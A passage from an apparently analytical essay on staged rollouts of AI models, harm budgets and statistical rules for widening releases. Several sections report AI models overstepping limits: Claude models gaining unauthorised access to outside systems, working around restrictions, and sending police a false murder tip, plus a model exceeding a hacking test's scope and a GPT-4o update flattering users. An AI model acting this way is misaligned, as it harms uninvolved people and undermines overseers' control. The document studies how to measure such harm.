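Attachment, by contrast, increased. Averaged over the month, the relationship-seeking versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, and this effect grew from week to week. They also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. In a stage of 10,000 users, that would be about 435 people. This pattern is a warning sign but doesn't establish addiction, and the trial found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health.

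A developer that used first-session ratings as a surrogate for long-term benefit would have chosen the versions that caused more attachment. A trial in France with 12,365 participants points to the same problem. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate dinner alone more often. Yet participants found the conversations pleasant, according to a Fortune article on the trial, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

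The British and French results on well-being differ, probably in part because the trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared versions of one model, while Fréget and colleagues compared regular AI conversations with ordinary life. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 296 new students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

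A staged rollout, like the trial by Kirk and colleagues, compares one model with another, so it would miss loneliness that both cause equally.

A result after four weeks is itself a surrogate for the result after a year. Most of the evidence over longer periods comes from studies without random assignment. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, describes a 12-month study in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots and chatbot use seemed to make them lonelier. If both are true, a developer can't determine the effect of heavy use from its usage logs.

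### The same people, week after week

People usually keep a new model once they have it, so their risk may depend on how long they have used it. Kirk and colleagues also ran a trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, the relationship-seeking versions had made no significant difference to their interest in AI companionship. A stage with 20,000 people who each have one conversation could therefore miss an effect that would appear in 1,000 people with 20 conversations each, although both total 20,000 conversations.

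Growth in the number of users can hide this kind of risk. Suppose that a user's chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 in the first week and rises by 1 in 10,000 each week after that, and that the number of users doubles every week. Half of the users are then in their first week, a quarter in their second and an eighth in their third, so the average is two weeks. The developer sees a steady rate of 2 in 10,000 per week for as long as the doubling continues. Eight weeks after growth stops, every user has had the model for eight more weeks, and the rate has risen to 10 in 10,000. The model hasn't changed, but the developer now has the kind of worsening effect that made the ramp algorithm fail in simulation.

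The developer can detect the rise earlier by grouping users by how long they have had the model and comparing each group with control users who joined at the same time. The first 1,000 users then show what may happen to later ones. But they aren't a typical sample, because frequent visitors tend to enter an experiment first, as The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* points out. In its simulation of two million users of a fantasy football site, the new version's share rises from 10% to 50% halfway through, and pooling all the data makes the worse version look better. The blog recommends comparing the versions within each period, then averaging the results weighted by the number of users in each period.

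Before admitting anyone new, the developer also has to reserve part of the harm budget for the harm it expects among people who already have the model, estimated using the risk for their length of use.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback stops new exposures, but harms that have already happened keep appearing at the rate at which people discover and report them.

Harm that is still developing may stop or even reverse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI (β = −0.16). Most of them used AI mainly for productivity, so a developer that looked for such harm only in emotional conversations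 would have missed much of it. But participants gave up AI altogether during the break, whereas a rollback returns users to the old model, which may do some of the same harm.

Taking a model away can also hurt people who have become attached to it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% of participants accepted an offer to say goodbye to the AI. A developer could make a rollback easier on users by announcing it in advance, but if the model is causing serious harm, each day of notice adds exposures.

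A rollback doesn't undo committed harm, so the developer has to plan for it while the ramp is still growing. Suppose the developer has a budget of 50 incidents, incidents appear after a delay of eight weeks, and it wants to see three before deciding to stop. The total can then be at most about 17 times the number seen, so the ramp can double four times in eight weeks, or once every two weeks. If the developer stops at the third incident, it should expect about 48 in all. About 45 of those will appear after the rollback, so it has to keep following both groups for at least another eight weeks.

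## Harms that spread between users or fall on other people

The calculations for rare and delayed harms treat exposures as independent, so harm to one user doesn't make harm to the next more likely. They also count only harm to the model's users. Neither assumption fits AI models well, because all users share one model and its output reaches people who have never used it.

### One cause, many incidents

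A model has the same flaw for everyone who uses it, whereas a company's employees mostly make different mistakes. If somebody publishes a way around the model's safeguards, thousands of people can try it the same afternoon.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outsider's computer system during a test of its hacking ability. The same partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Because the incidents share this origin, treating them as four independent events would give a wrong estimate of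 how often such incidents happen.

Even a weak link between exposures has a large effect on the total. Suppose that a stage has m exposures, that the harm in each has a variance of s², and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of the m variances, plus a covariance of ρs² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the total = ms² + m(m − 1)ρs² = ms² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

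The factor in square brackets is the variance inflation. For 100,000 exposures and a correlation of only 0.001, it is 1 + 99,999 · 0.001, or about 101, so the standard deviation is about ten times as large as it would be with independent exposures.

| Exposures | Variance inflation at ρ = 0.001 | Independent exposures that would give an equally precise average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 909 |
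| 100,000 | 101 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 999 |

The last column is m divided by the inflation, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1,000 here. Beyond a few thousand exposures, a larger stage puts more people at risk but hardly improves the estimate of the average. The developer learns more from several stages at different times, provided that the shared causes differ between them.

Suppose a harm affects 1 exposure in 10,000, and the budget is 50 incidents. A stage of 100,000 exposures would cause 10 incidents on average. If the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin, meaning 50 or more incidents, is less than one in a trillion.

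Now suppose instead that the harm comes entirely from one misuse technique. There is a 1 in 11 chance that somebody publishes it at the start of the stage, in which case it causes about 110 incidents, and otherwise there are none. The average is still 10, and the correlation between exposures works out at 0.001. But the chance of ruin is now 9%:

| Exposures in the stage | Chance of ruin, independent exposures | Chance of ruin, shared technique |
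|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | almost zero | 0.4% |
| 54,000 | almost zero | 8% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | 9% |
| 337,000 | 0.5% | 9% |

With a ruin tolerance of 0.51% for the stage, as in the worked ramp, the developer could include about 337,000 exposures if they were independent, but only about 35,000 with the shared technique.

Correcting the variance is not enough to find the smaller figure. A normal distribution with the inflated variance would allow about 54,000 exposures, but at that size the true chance of ruin is 16 times the tolerance. It is better for the developer to estimate how much harm the worst plausible shared failure would do in a stage of a given size, and to choose a size that keeps that harm within the budget.

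A stage with no incidents is also less reassuring. The stage of 100,000 has none ten times out of eleven. The rule of three would then put the rate below 3 in 100,000, but once the technique is public, it causes harm more than 35 times as often.

The ramp algorithm of Li and colleagues already allows for one kind of correlation through the term m²u, which covers the error in the estimated average that all treated users share. But u shrinks as outcomes arrive. This is appropriate for a flaw that was in the model from the start, since the early stages would probably have revealed it, though not for a technique that somebody discovers in the fifth stage. To allow for such a discovery, the developer would need to add a term m²w, where w is the variance of causes that affect a whole stage. This variance should not shrink merely because the first four stages showed little harm.

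Even a very large stage can't provide an estimate of w on its own, because everyone in it shares the same conditions, so the developer has to compare different weeks. If exposures are independent, a count that averages 100 incidents a week should stay between about 80 and 120 in 19 weeks out of 20. Larger swings point to shared causes. A steady record is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how bad the first shared failure will be.

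But the developer can fix a shared cause for everybody at once. If the stage of 100,000 lasts a week and the developer blocks the technique within a day of its publication, it should expect about 16 incidents instead of 110. A fast fix can therefore protect the budget as effectively as a much smaller stage.

### When the control group meets the new model's output

Li and colleagues assume no interference, meaning that a user's outcome depends only on that user's own model. Suppose a company with 100,000 users gives 10% of them a new coding assistant. Some of those users publish faulty code that the assistant wrote, and people with and without the new assistant install it.

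| Source of the incidents | Treatment group (10,000 users) | Control group (90,000 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Would have happened with the old model anyway | 10 | 90 |
| The user's own new assistant | 20 | 0 |
| Faulty code from treated users | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 35 | 135 |
| Total per 10,000 users | 35 | 15 |

The company sees only the totals. The treatment group has 20 more incidents per 10,000 users than the control group, so the company concludes that the new assistant has caused 20 incidents, when it has actually caused 70, enough to exceed a harm budget of 50. The error matters even more for the launch decision. At full release, ten times as many people would publish faulty code, and incidents would rise by 70 per 10,000 users, 3.5 times the measured difference.

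Scams can have the same effect. If the new model helps some users write more convincing scams, people in both groups lose money, and those losses cancel out in the comparison. Victims who use neither model don't appear in the table.

Interference can also exaggerate the difference between the treatment and control groups. If the new model helps treated companies improve their security, attackers may turn to companies in the control group. The model then looks more protective than it will be once every company has it.

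### Looking for interference between stages

A growing rollout can help detect some of this. Without interference, the gap between the treated and untreated groups should stay about the same as the treated share grows, and Han, Li and colleagues (2022) use this to test for interference in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*. In one LinkedIn experiment, the gap shrank as more members got a new feature. The feature improved the information that advertisers use to target members, so while few members had it, they received more adverts than the rest. The advertisers' total budget hardly grew as the feature spread, so each member with it received fewer extra adverts.

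Han and colleagues turn this observation into two statistical tests. The more general one needs a guess about who affects whom, such as a list of each user's contacts. For two stages it works like this:

1. Choose a group of users whose version did not change between the stages.
2. For each of them, calculate the change in outcome and the change in the share of contacts who have the new version.
3. Measure how closely the two changes go together.
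4. Shuffle the treatment histories of all the other users at random, recalculate the shares and measure again. Do this B times.

If k of the B shuffles produce a relationship at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 200 shuffles and k = 1, it is about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This test relies on random assignment at every stage and on treated users keeping the new version. A wrong guess about contacts can't cause false alarms, but it makes real interference harder to find.

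The simpler test needs no list of contacts. It pairs users who had the new version in both stages with users who had the old one in both, and checks whether the difference in outcomes within pairs changed between stages. But it assumes that effects don't carry over from one stage to the next and that outside events shift everyone's outcomes by the same amount.

Han and colleagues compared the tests in simulations on a college friendship network of 1,657 people, with 10%, 25% and 50% of them treated. The simpler test detected interference more often, and the general one improved when it could use more stages. LinkedIn runs the simpler test by default after the 25% stage of experiments in its advertising market. Experiments with strong signs of interference get priority on a separate platform that splits the market in half. That platform can run only one experiment at a time, and teams had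 been waiting weeks to use it.

The simpler test would miss the faulty code in the example above. With 25% of users treated, the rates rise to 42.5 incidents per 10,000 in the treatment group and 22.5 in the control group, so the gap is still 20. The control group's rate has gone up by half, but the test attributes any equal change in both groups to outside events. It is therefore least able to detect the harms most likely to reach everybody, such as faulty public code or scams.

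It can also raise false alarms. If a user's risk grows with time spent on the new model, or if someone publishes a misuse technique that works only on that model, the gap changes even without interference.

The general test could find the faulty code if the company knew whose code each user had installed. But when a harm affects a few users in 10,000, almost nobody's outcome changes between stages, so the test needs a very large rollout. The company must also decide in advance how many stages to compare. If it tested after every stage and stopped at the first alarm, false alarms would be more common than the p-value suggests, a problem that Han and colleagues leave open.

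A developer that finds interference can randomise whole groups instead of individuals, which Han and colleagues mention as a next step. It might give the new assistant to entire companies, so that most of the faulty code stays among treated users. This helps with code that companies write for themselves, but not with public code libraries or scams that can reach anyone with an email address.

### Attackers don't arrive at random

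If 1 user in 100,000 wants to use the model for a serious attack, a stage of 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 90% chance of including no attackers. The developer should therefore expect to see no serious attacks during the stage, even if every attacker who gets the model succeeds.

If the share of attackers stays the same, a full release to 10 million users will include about 100 of them. But the share may rise, because the old model may have been so little use for attacks that many would-be attackers had no reason to open an account. If the new model is much better and word gets out, another 900 might sign up. Even a perfect experiment on the existing users could not have counted them, since they were in neither the treatment group nor the control group.

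Attackers who already have accounts can get around the draw. Suppose that chance decides separately for each account, and that 1% of accounts get the new model. Somebody who opens 100 accounts will get it on at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

With 5% of accounts treated, the probability is over 99%. The developer can reduce this problem by randomly selecting verified people or companies, but attackers may still buy or steal access from someone who has it.

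For these reasons, multiplying the misuse per user in one stage by the number of users in the next gives a poor forecast. The error is likely to be largest for the most dangerous models, because they attract the most new attackers. Expert testers who try hard to misuse the model give better evidence of what an attacker could do with it, but they can't show how many attackers will come. To estimate that number, the developer has to look outside the experiment, for instance at how many accounts it has closed for attacks and what people pay for stolen access.

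### Tracing harm back to a group

Randomisation can show that a model causes harm even when nobody can tell which cases it caused. Suppose each group has 50,000 users, and 60 users in the treatment group and 30 in the control group lose a database. If the models were equally safe, chance would put 60 or more of the 90 losses in the treatment group only about once in a thousand times. The new model therefore probably caused about 30 of the losses.

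The comparison works only if somebody records which group each loss belongs to. If the developer can trace just one loss in five, it might see 12 against 6, and chance alone would produce at least 12 out of 18 about 12% of the time. If it can't trace any of the 90 reported losses, it can't compare the groups.

Victims who never used the model don't belong to either group. To include them, the developer has to find out which user's exposure led to the harm, and this is harder for some kinds of harm than for others.

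A fraud victim usually knows what the message said and how much money is missing, and a bank or the police may have a record of the loss. The developer may have the conversation in which a user wrote the message, and it knows which group that user was in, but not whether anybody paid. Unless someone matches the two records, the loss won't be counted in either group. The developer can instead compare how many conversations in each group seem to involve writing scams. But this count is a poor measure of the damage, because one conversation may lead to no victims and another to thousands.

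Victims of a cyberattack may not notice it for a long time, and those who do can rarely tell which model the attacker used, let alone which version. A developer can sometimes find incidents by searching its own records instead. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that this search had missed. Anthropic discovered that set in August while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

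Once Anthropic had found the transcripts, it knew which model was responsible and didn't need a control group. But the transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests, and the model had carried out the intrusions itself. If a customer copies code from a conversation and uses it in an attack elsewhere, the transcript won't include the attack.

Attribution becomes ambiguous when a task uses several models. Suppose that one developer supplies a planner, another supplies the model that carries out the plans, and a customer connects the two. Their new versions are harmless separately but misunderstand each other:

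| Incidents per 10,000 tasks | Old executor | New executor |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 2 | 2 |
| New planner | 2 | 12 |

If the planner's developer runs a randomised ramp before the new executor comes out, it finds no difference between the new planner and the old one. It finds 1 extra incident per 10,000 when the new executor is used in 10% of tasks, and 10 when it is used in all of them. Each result correctly measures the effect of replacing only the planner at that time, but this effect depends on how widely the new executor is used, even though the new planner itself stays the same.

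After both launches, either developer could prevent 10 incidents per 10,000 tasks by returning to its old model. If both count those incidents against their harm budgets, the same 10 are counted twice. To find the cause, somebody has to record which version of each developer's model was used for every task. The customer is best placed to do that, since neither developer normally sees which version of the other's model is in use.

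### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases against which such records can be tested. In these cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data or worked around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

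Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was doing an automated exercise in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited several kinds of action, including purchases, but not submitting forms.

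The model sent the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, which showed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

The people at risk were the victim's family and the investigators, who might have followed a false lead. The spam marking probably prevented most of the harm, although the police still had to look into the matter and called the delay "unacceptable". None of these people was using Claude; the only user was Anthropic, which was running the exercise and lost nothing from the tip itself.

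The police and Anthropic could each have recorded the incident, but neither alone had enough information to count it against a particular model. The police had the tip but didn't know that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had the model's side of the exchange but took about two months to detect and report the case.

If the exercise had been part of a randomised ramp, a ledger of harm to users would have shown one exposure and no harm. It might even have shown a benefit, because the model completed the task it had set itself.

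The same ledger would have missed a more serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute was the user in every run, so a ledger of harm to users would show 43 exposures and no victims. The nine runs with incidents would appear only if the ledger counted harm to anyone. The rate of nine in 43 does not predict the rate in ordinary use, because the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models.

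A developer can close this gap by counting the harm each exposure causes to anyone, instead of the harm its user suffers. This would also correct the count in the coding example. The company would sort incidents by where the code came from and assign the 50 from published code to the treated users who published it, so the control group's incidents would no longer hide the new assistant's effect.

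To trace these harms, the developer needs a log of every action that changes something outside the conversation, such as submitting a form, with the time, the website, the model version and the user's group. If a website owner complained, the developer could trace the complaint to an exposure. Even before anyone complained, it could compare how often the two models submitted forms without permission. The log would also have to cover tests and internal use. A harm budget that counted only customers' use would have left out every case in Anthropic's October report, all of which arose in evaluations or in the company's own use of Claude.

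The log would record what the model did, but not how much damage followed. A tip that ends up in a spam folder does very little harm, while the same tip in an active investigation could lead detectives to an innocent person. To decide how much harm to count, the developer has to ask the people affected, but it can ask only those it can identify.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in the October report to what it calls "persistence", according to Fortune, which means that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The websites were largely unrelated, but the same tendency in the model could cause trouble on all of them. A developer that counted the cases as independent would therefore underestimate how much the total could vary in a wider rollout.

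Anthropic said that it would change its training to make such behaviour less likely. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such actions. In effect, it allowed no such exposures while it could not count the harm they caused.

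## Other rules for widening a release, and a combined one

The budget formula of Li and colleagues works for harms that appear quickly and that a developer can count user by user. Many harms of AI models appear slowly or can't be counted that way. Software companies, cancer researchers and vehicle-safety engineers have developed other rules for widening access to something that might be dangerous, which require different information. A developer can combine several of these rules if it knows what each one guarantees.

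### LinkedIn's daily risk check

Xu and colleagues built their framework around speed, quality and risk. They define the risk of giving a feature to a share q of users as

R(q) = |δ| · r · q,

where δ is the relative change in a metric among affected users and r is the share of users the feature affects. LinkedIn may widen the release to q if R(q) is no higher than a tolerance τ, which the metric's owner sets by deciding how much one experiment may hurt it in a day. Suppose a feature lowers revenue by 5% among the 20% of users it affects. At a 10% rollout the risk is 0.1%, and at 25% it is 0.25%. With a tolerance of 0.2%, the company may go to 10% but not to 25%. Neither r nor q can count as less than a set minimum, so a terrible feature doesn't pass merely because few people see it.

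LinkedIn has to estimate δ, so every day a sequential test compares the risk with the tolerance and recommends widening, stopping or waiting. The company accepts up to a 20% chance of calling a risky step safe, because it can find bad experiments quickly, but only a 1% chance of calling a safe step risky. If the test is still undecided after seven days, the system treats the effect as zero and recommends widening. That default is dangerous for rare harms, because a stage too small to contain an incident will often leave the test undecided.

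Xu and colleagues replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. It widened 71% of them to half the users in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken, and stopped the other 29%. The replay tested speed and consistency, but it couldn't show how much harm the rule would have prevented.

The formula ignores the sign of δ because Xu and colleagues had often seen a rise in a metric turn out to be bad. A large jump in daily return visits, like the one that helped OpenAI choose the GPT-4o update that flattered users, would have counted as a risk. But the framework has no budget for the whole rollout, so a feature that does slightly less damage each day than the daily tolerance can continue for weeks.

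### Uber's automatic ramp

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system from Uber with separate parts for raising alarms and choosing stage sizes. The alarm is a mixture sequential probability ratio test. It divides the likelihood of the data if the versions differ, averaged over a range of possible differences, by the likelihood if they are equal. A high ratio triggers the alarm. Because one person can produce many sessions, treating sessions as independent would cause too many false alarms. The system therefore splits users into groups and recalculates the result with each group left out in turn to see how much it varies.

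The simplest way to choose stage sizes is a fixed timetable. A second method aims for enough users to detect a chosen difference, and a third limits the loss:

P(Nδ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R.

Here N is the number of treated users, δ is the average effect per user, and C is the tolerable loss. This is close to the ruin condition of Li and colleagues, but R applies anew at each stage instead of being shared across the rollout. The share of treated users never shrinks unless the company withdraws the feature completely. If the formula adds no new users, existing users keep the feature and their losses can continue. The printed formula for that share also swaps a minimum and a maximum. Taken literally, it would give the feature to at least half the users immediately.

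In 200 simulated rollouts based on real data, with an artificial fault and R set to 10%, the loss-limiting method and a slow timetable each exceeded the tolerable loss 12% of the time, compared with 22% for a faster timetable. The loss-limiting method was quicker than the slow timetable, finding the fault after 44 hours on average instead of 58 and releasing a harmless feature to everybody in 52 hours instead of 67.

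### A test that can run at any moment

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms only if the company runs it once, at a time it chose beforehand. Netflix's engineers kept rerunning such tests during releases, hoping to catch faults early, and each rerun added to the chance of a false alarm. An anytime-valid test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however often the company runs it.

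Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, applied such tests to new versions of Netflix's app. The tests took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped titles from playing, and 65 seconds to detect one that delayed playback. Netflix's existing method would have needed at least 30 minutes. The tests compare the whole distribution of delays because a release can make the longest delays much worse without changing the average.

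Those results depended on a very fast stream of events. When events arrive slowly, the test lasts longer and patterns of use change while it runs. Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, avoid this problem by looking only at which group each event comes from. Outside conditions that raise or lower both groups' rates in the same proportion then don't affect the comparison.

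The test works well for a rare harm such as a lost database. Let θ be the treatment group's share of the users in the test. If the two models are equally harmful, each new incident comes from the treatment group with probability θ. After n incidents, k of them in the treatment group, the test calculates

W = [k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!] / [θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k)].

W behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the models differ. If they don't differ, the bets are fair, and the chance that W ever reaches 1/u is at most u. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the developer raises the alarm when W reaches 20.

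With equal groups, θ is ½. If the first seven incidents are all in the treatment group, W is 128/8 = 16, and an eighth takes it to 256/9 = 28. When the control group has incidents too, the treatment group needs more of them:

| Incidents in the control group | Incidents in the treatment group needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 29 |

A one-sided test planned for a single look after five incidents would have rejected equality at five to none. A test that allows looks at any time needs three more incidents in this case. It also assumes that incidents are independent, so a single published misuse technique could trigger a rejection by causing all eight.

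A developer that wants to know how much worse the new model is can use the method in *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes*, which gives a range for the difference between the groups' accumulated rates that is valid at all times. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) describes a test at a streaming company, where a code rewrite meant to speed up playback made it crash. The difference showed up almost immediately in customers' support calls.

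In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren argue that the choice of test depends on a company's data infrastructure. If incident reports arrive once a day, a test with a few planned looks at the data may be enough.

None of these tests limits total harm. An anytime-valid test guarantees

P(an alarm ever sounds, if the models are equally harmful) ≤ u,

while a harm budget needs

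P(total harm uses up the budget) ≤ δ.

Suppose the groups are equal and the new model causes incidents three times as often as the old one. The test typically raises an alarm after about 28 incidents in the treatment group and 9 in the control group, when the new model has caused about 19 extra. If the new model is only 5% worse, detection takes about 26,000 incidents across both groups. About 640 of those are extra, nearly 13 times a budget of 50. The test also doesn't limit how many people get the model before the first report arrives. A budget, by contrast, can run out before anyone knows whether the new model is worse.

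### Raising the dose

Early cancer trials look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Researchers define it as the dose at which a set share of patients, often a third, would have a serious toxic reaction. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) reviews a method that updates the probability distribution for this dose as results arrive. The next patient gets the dose that has a probability α of being too high.

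In a 1999 trial of the drug R115777, doses could range from 60 to 600 mg per square metre of body surface. Researchers began with α = 0.3 and raised it gradually to 0.5. After 33 patients, the method's recommended dose for the next patient was 328 mg per square metre. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of ceritinib that used the largest dose with less than a 25% probability that the risk of a serious reaction exceeded 33%.

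The R115777 researchers accepted the least risk of an overdose when they knew least about the drug. For a rollout of unknown length, Li and colleagues suggest a shrinking tolerance, which puts most of the accepted risk in the first stage. An AI developer could instead follow the trials by giving the early stages a smaller part of the ruin tolerance.

Dose escalation limits the risk to each patient but not the total harm. About a third of patients have a serious reaction at the tolerated dose, so treating more patients causes more serious reactions. The closest equivalent of a dose in an AI release is therefore what the model is allowed to do, not how many people have it. A developer could let an agent work unsupervised for one hour, then four, then twelve, and use a harm budget to decide how many users get each setting.

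Tighiouart and Rogatko also show that, in a trial of naptumonab estafenatox, choosing doses without accounting for an important predictor of toxicity would give many patients severe side effects and others too little of the drug. A single limit on an agent's unsupervised time could similarly be too strict for engineers and too loose for beginners.

### From safe kilometres to more vehicles

Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle is at least as safe, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask the more modest question of how much further a small fleet with no mishaps so far can drive with a high probability of still having none.

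Let p be the probability, judged before any driving, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, let x be the probability that it would have come through all the driving so far without a mishap. If the planned driving is k times the past amount, a faulty system would get through both with probability x^(k+1). Bayes' theorem then gives

P(no future mishap | none so far) = [p + (1 − p)x^(k+1)] / [p + (1 − p)x].

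Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues take the worst case. With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the result is lowest, at 0.94, when x is about 0.69. So the most dangerous fault is one rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far, but common enough to show up in five times as much driving.

For 95% confidence in no further mishaps, they calculate how sure the developer must have been at the start:

| Planned operation as a multiple of past operation | Required p |
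|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

Past operation helps most when the next step is small. A developer that wants to drive 100 times as far must already have nearly all of its 95% confidence before it starts. The first step has to rest on p alone, because there is no past operation yet.

This confidence covers less time when use is growing. With k = 5, one safe year justifies five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about one and a half if new vehicles join at a steady rate. If total use doubles every week, as it could in an AI rollout, a safe record of any length justifies only the next 2.6 weeks at the same k.

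A high probability of no fault may be realistic for a simple safety monitor on a machine in a mine, but Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for a car in ordinary traffic. For the car, the developer can use a very low mishap rate in place of zero, which is a good approximation over a short period. One of their examples starts with 80% confidence that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million km. The fleet can then grow from one car to three to nine in successive months, with 90% confidence in no mishap.

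The proof does not suit a general AI model well, because such a model already misbehaves at known rates. It works better for a narrow, severe failure, such as an agent getting past a simple permission check. Even then, one mishap removes all the confidence gained from past operation. Changing the system also undermines that confidence, unless the developer can show that the change made nothing worse.

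*SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a lecture on safety-critical systems, objects that arguments of this kind expose other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. It proposes widening operation as the full safety case becomes stronger instead of relying on mishap-free driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) summarises Bishop and colleagues' reply that gradual operation is inevitable because any safety claim made beforehand may be wrong. The objection still has force, because a developer with p = 0.82 accepts up to an 18% chance that the system has a fault, and people who never agreed to the test may be the first to discover it.

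### One update under three limits

These rules make different decisions, so a developer can't simply replace one with another:

| Rule | Input | Decision | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's framework | Metrics and tolerable daily damage | Widen, wait or stop | Limited error in each test, until the day-seven default |
| Uber's loss-limiting ramp | Metrics, a prior and tolerable loss | Size of the next stage | Limited chance of excess loss, recalculated at each stage |
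| Anytime-valid count test | The group each incident came from | Whether to raise an alarm | Limited chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| Dose escalation | Reactions at each dose | The next dose | Limited chance that the dose is too high |
| Vehicle proof | Prior confidence and mishap-free use | How much further to operate | Minimum probability of no mishap |
| Budget formula | Outcomes, a prior and a harm budget | Size of the next stage | Limited chance of using up the budget |

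Imagine a company with 200,000 weekly users that wants to release an update to its coding assistant. The update finishes tasks faster but may do several kinds of harm, and the company handles them differently:

- **Unwanted file changes** are frequent and show up within hours. The budget formula limits them to 20,000 more than the old model would have made.
- **Lost archives** can take four weeks to come to light, so the company waits four weeks after each stage. The gamma–Poisson formula then sets the next stage so that a tenth loss is unlikely.
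- **Harm to other people**, such as scams or faulty published code, can't be counted per user. The company caps a stage at 5,000 users until outside testers have tried to misuse the update, and at 50,000 after that. Only vetted security firms get a feature that writes working attacks, and the whole update must first pass tests of whether it stays within its permitted targets.

The size of the next stage is the smallest of the three sizes, or zero during a waiting period, after a failed test, or while an alarm is unresolved. The company also runs the anytime-valid test on lost databases. It restarts the test at each stage and allows a 1.25% chance of a false alarm, so W has to reach 80.

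The total ruin tolerance of 5% is split equally between the file-change and archive budgets, which gives each budget about 0.63% per stage over four stages. If the company had given each budget the full 5%, the chance that at least one ran out could have been nearly 10%. The exposure cap has no such probability attached.

Each stage lasts a week, after which its users return to the old model. A control group of 100,000 users keeps the old model throughout. Before the first stage, the company expects each model to average two unwanted changes per user. Its uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 1 for the new model and 0.1 for the old one. Individual outcomes have a variance of 10, and the prior for lost archives is the same 1 in 10,000 used earlier.

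| Stage | Starts in week | Budget formula | Archive limit | Exposure cap | Users admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8,000 | 15,200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 33,900 | 22,700 | 50,000 | 22,700 |
| 3 | 11 | 16,700 | 33,300 | 50,000 | 16,700 |
| 4 | 16 | 5,000 | 11,300 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

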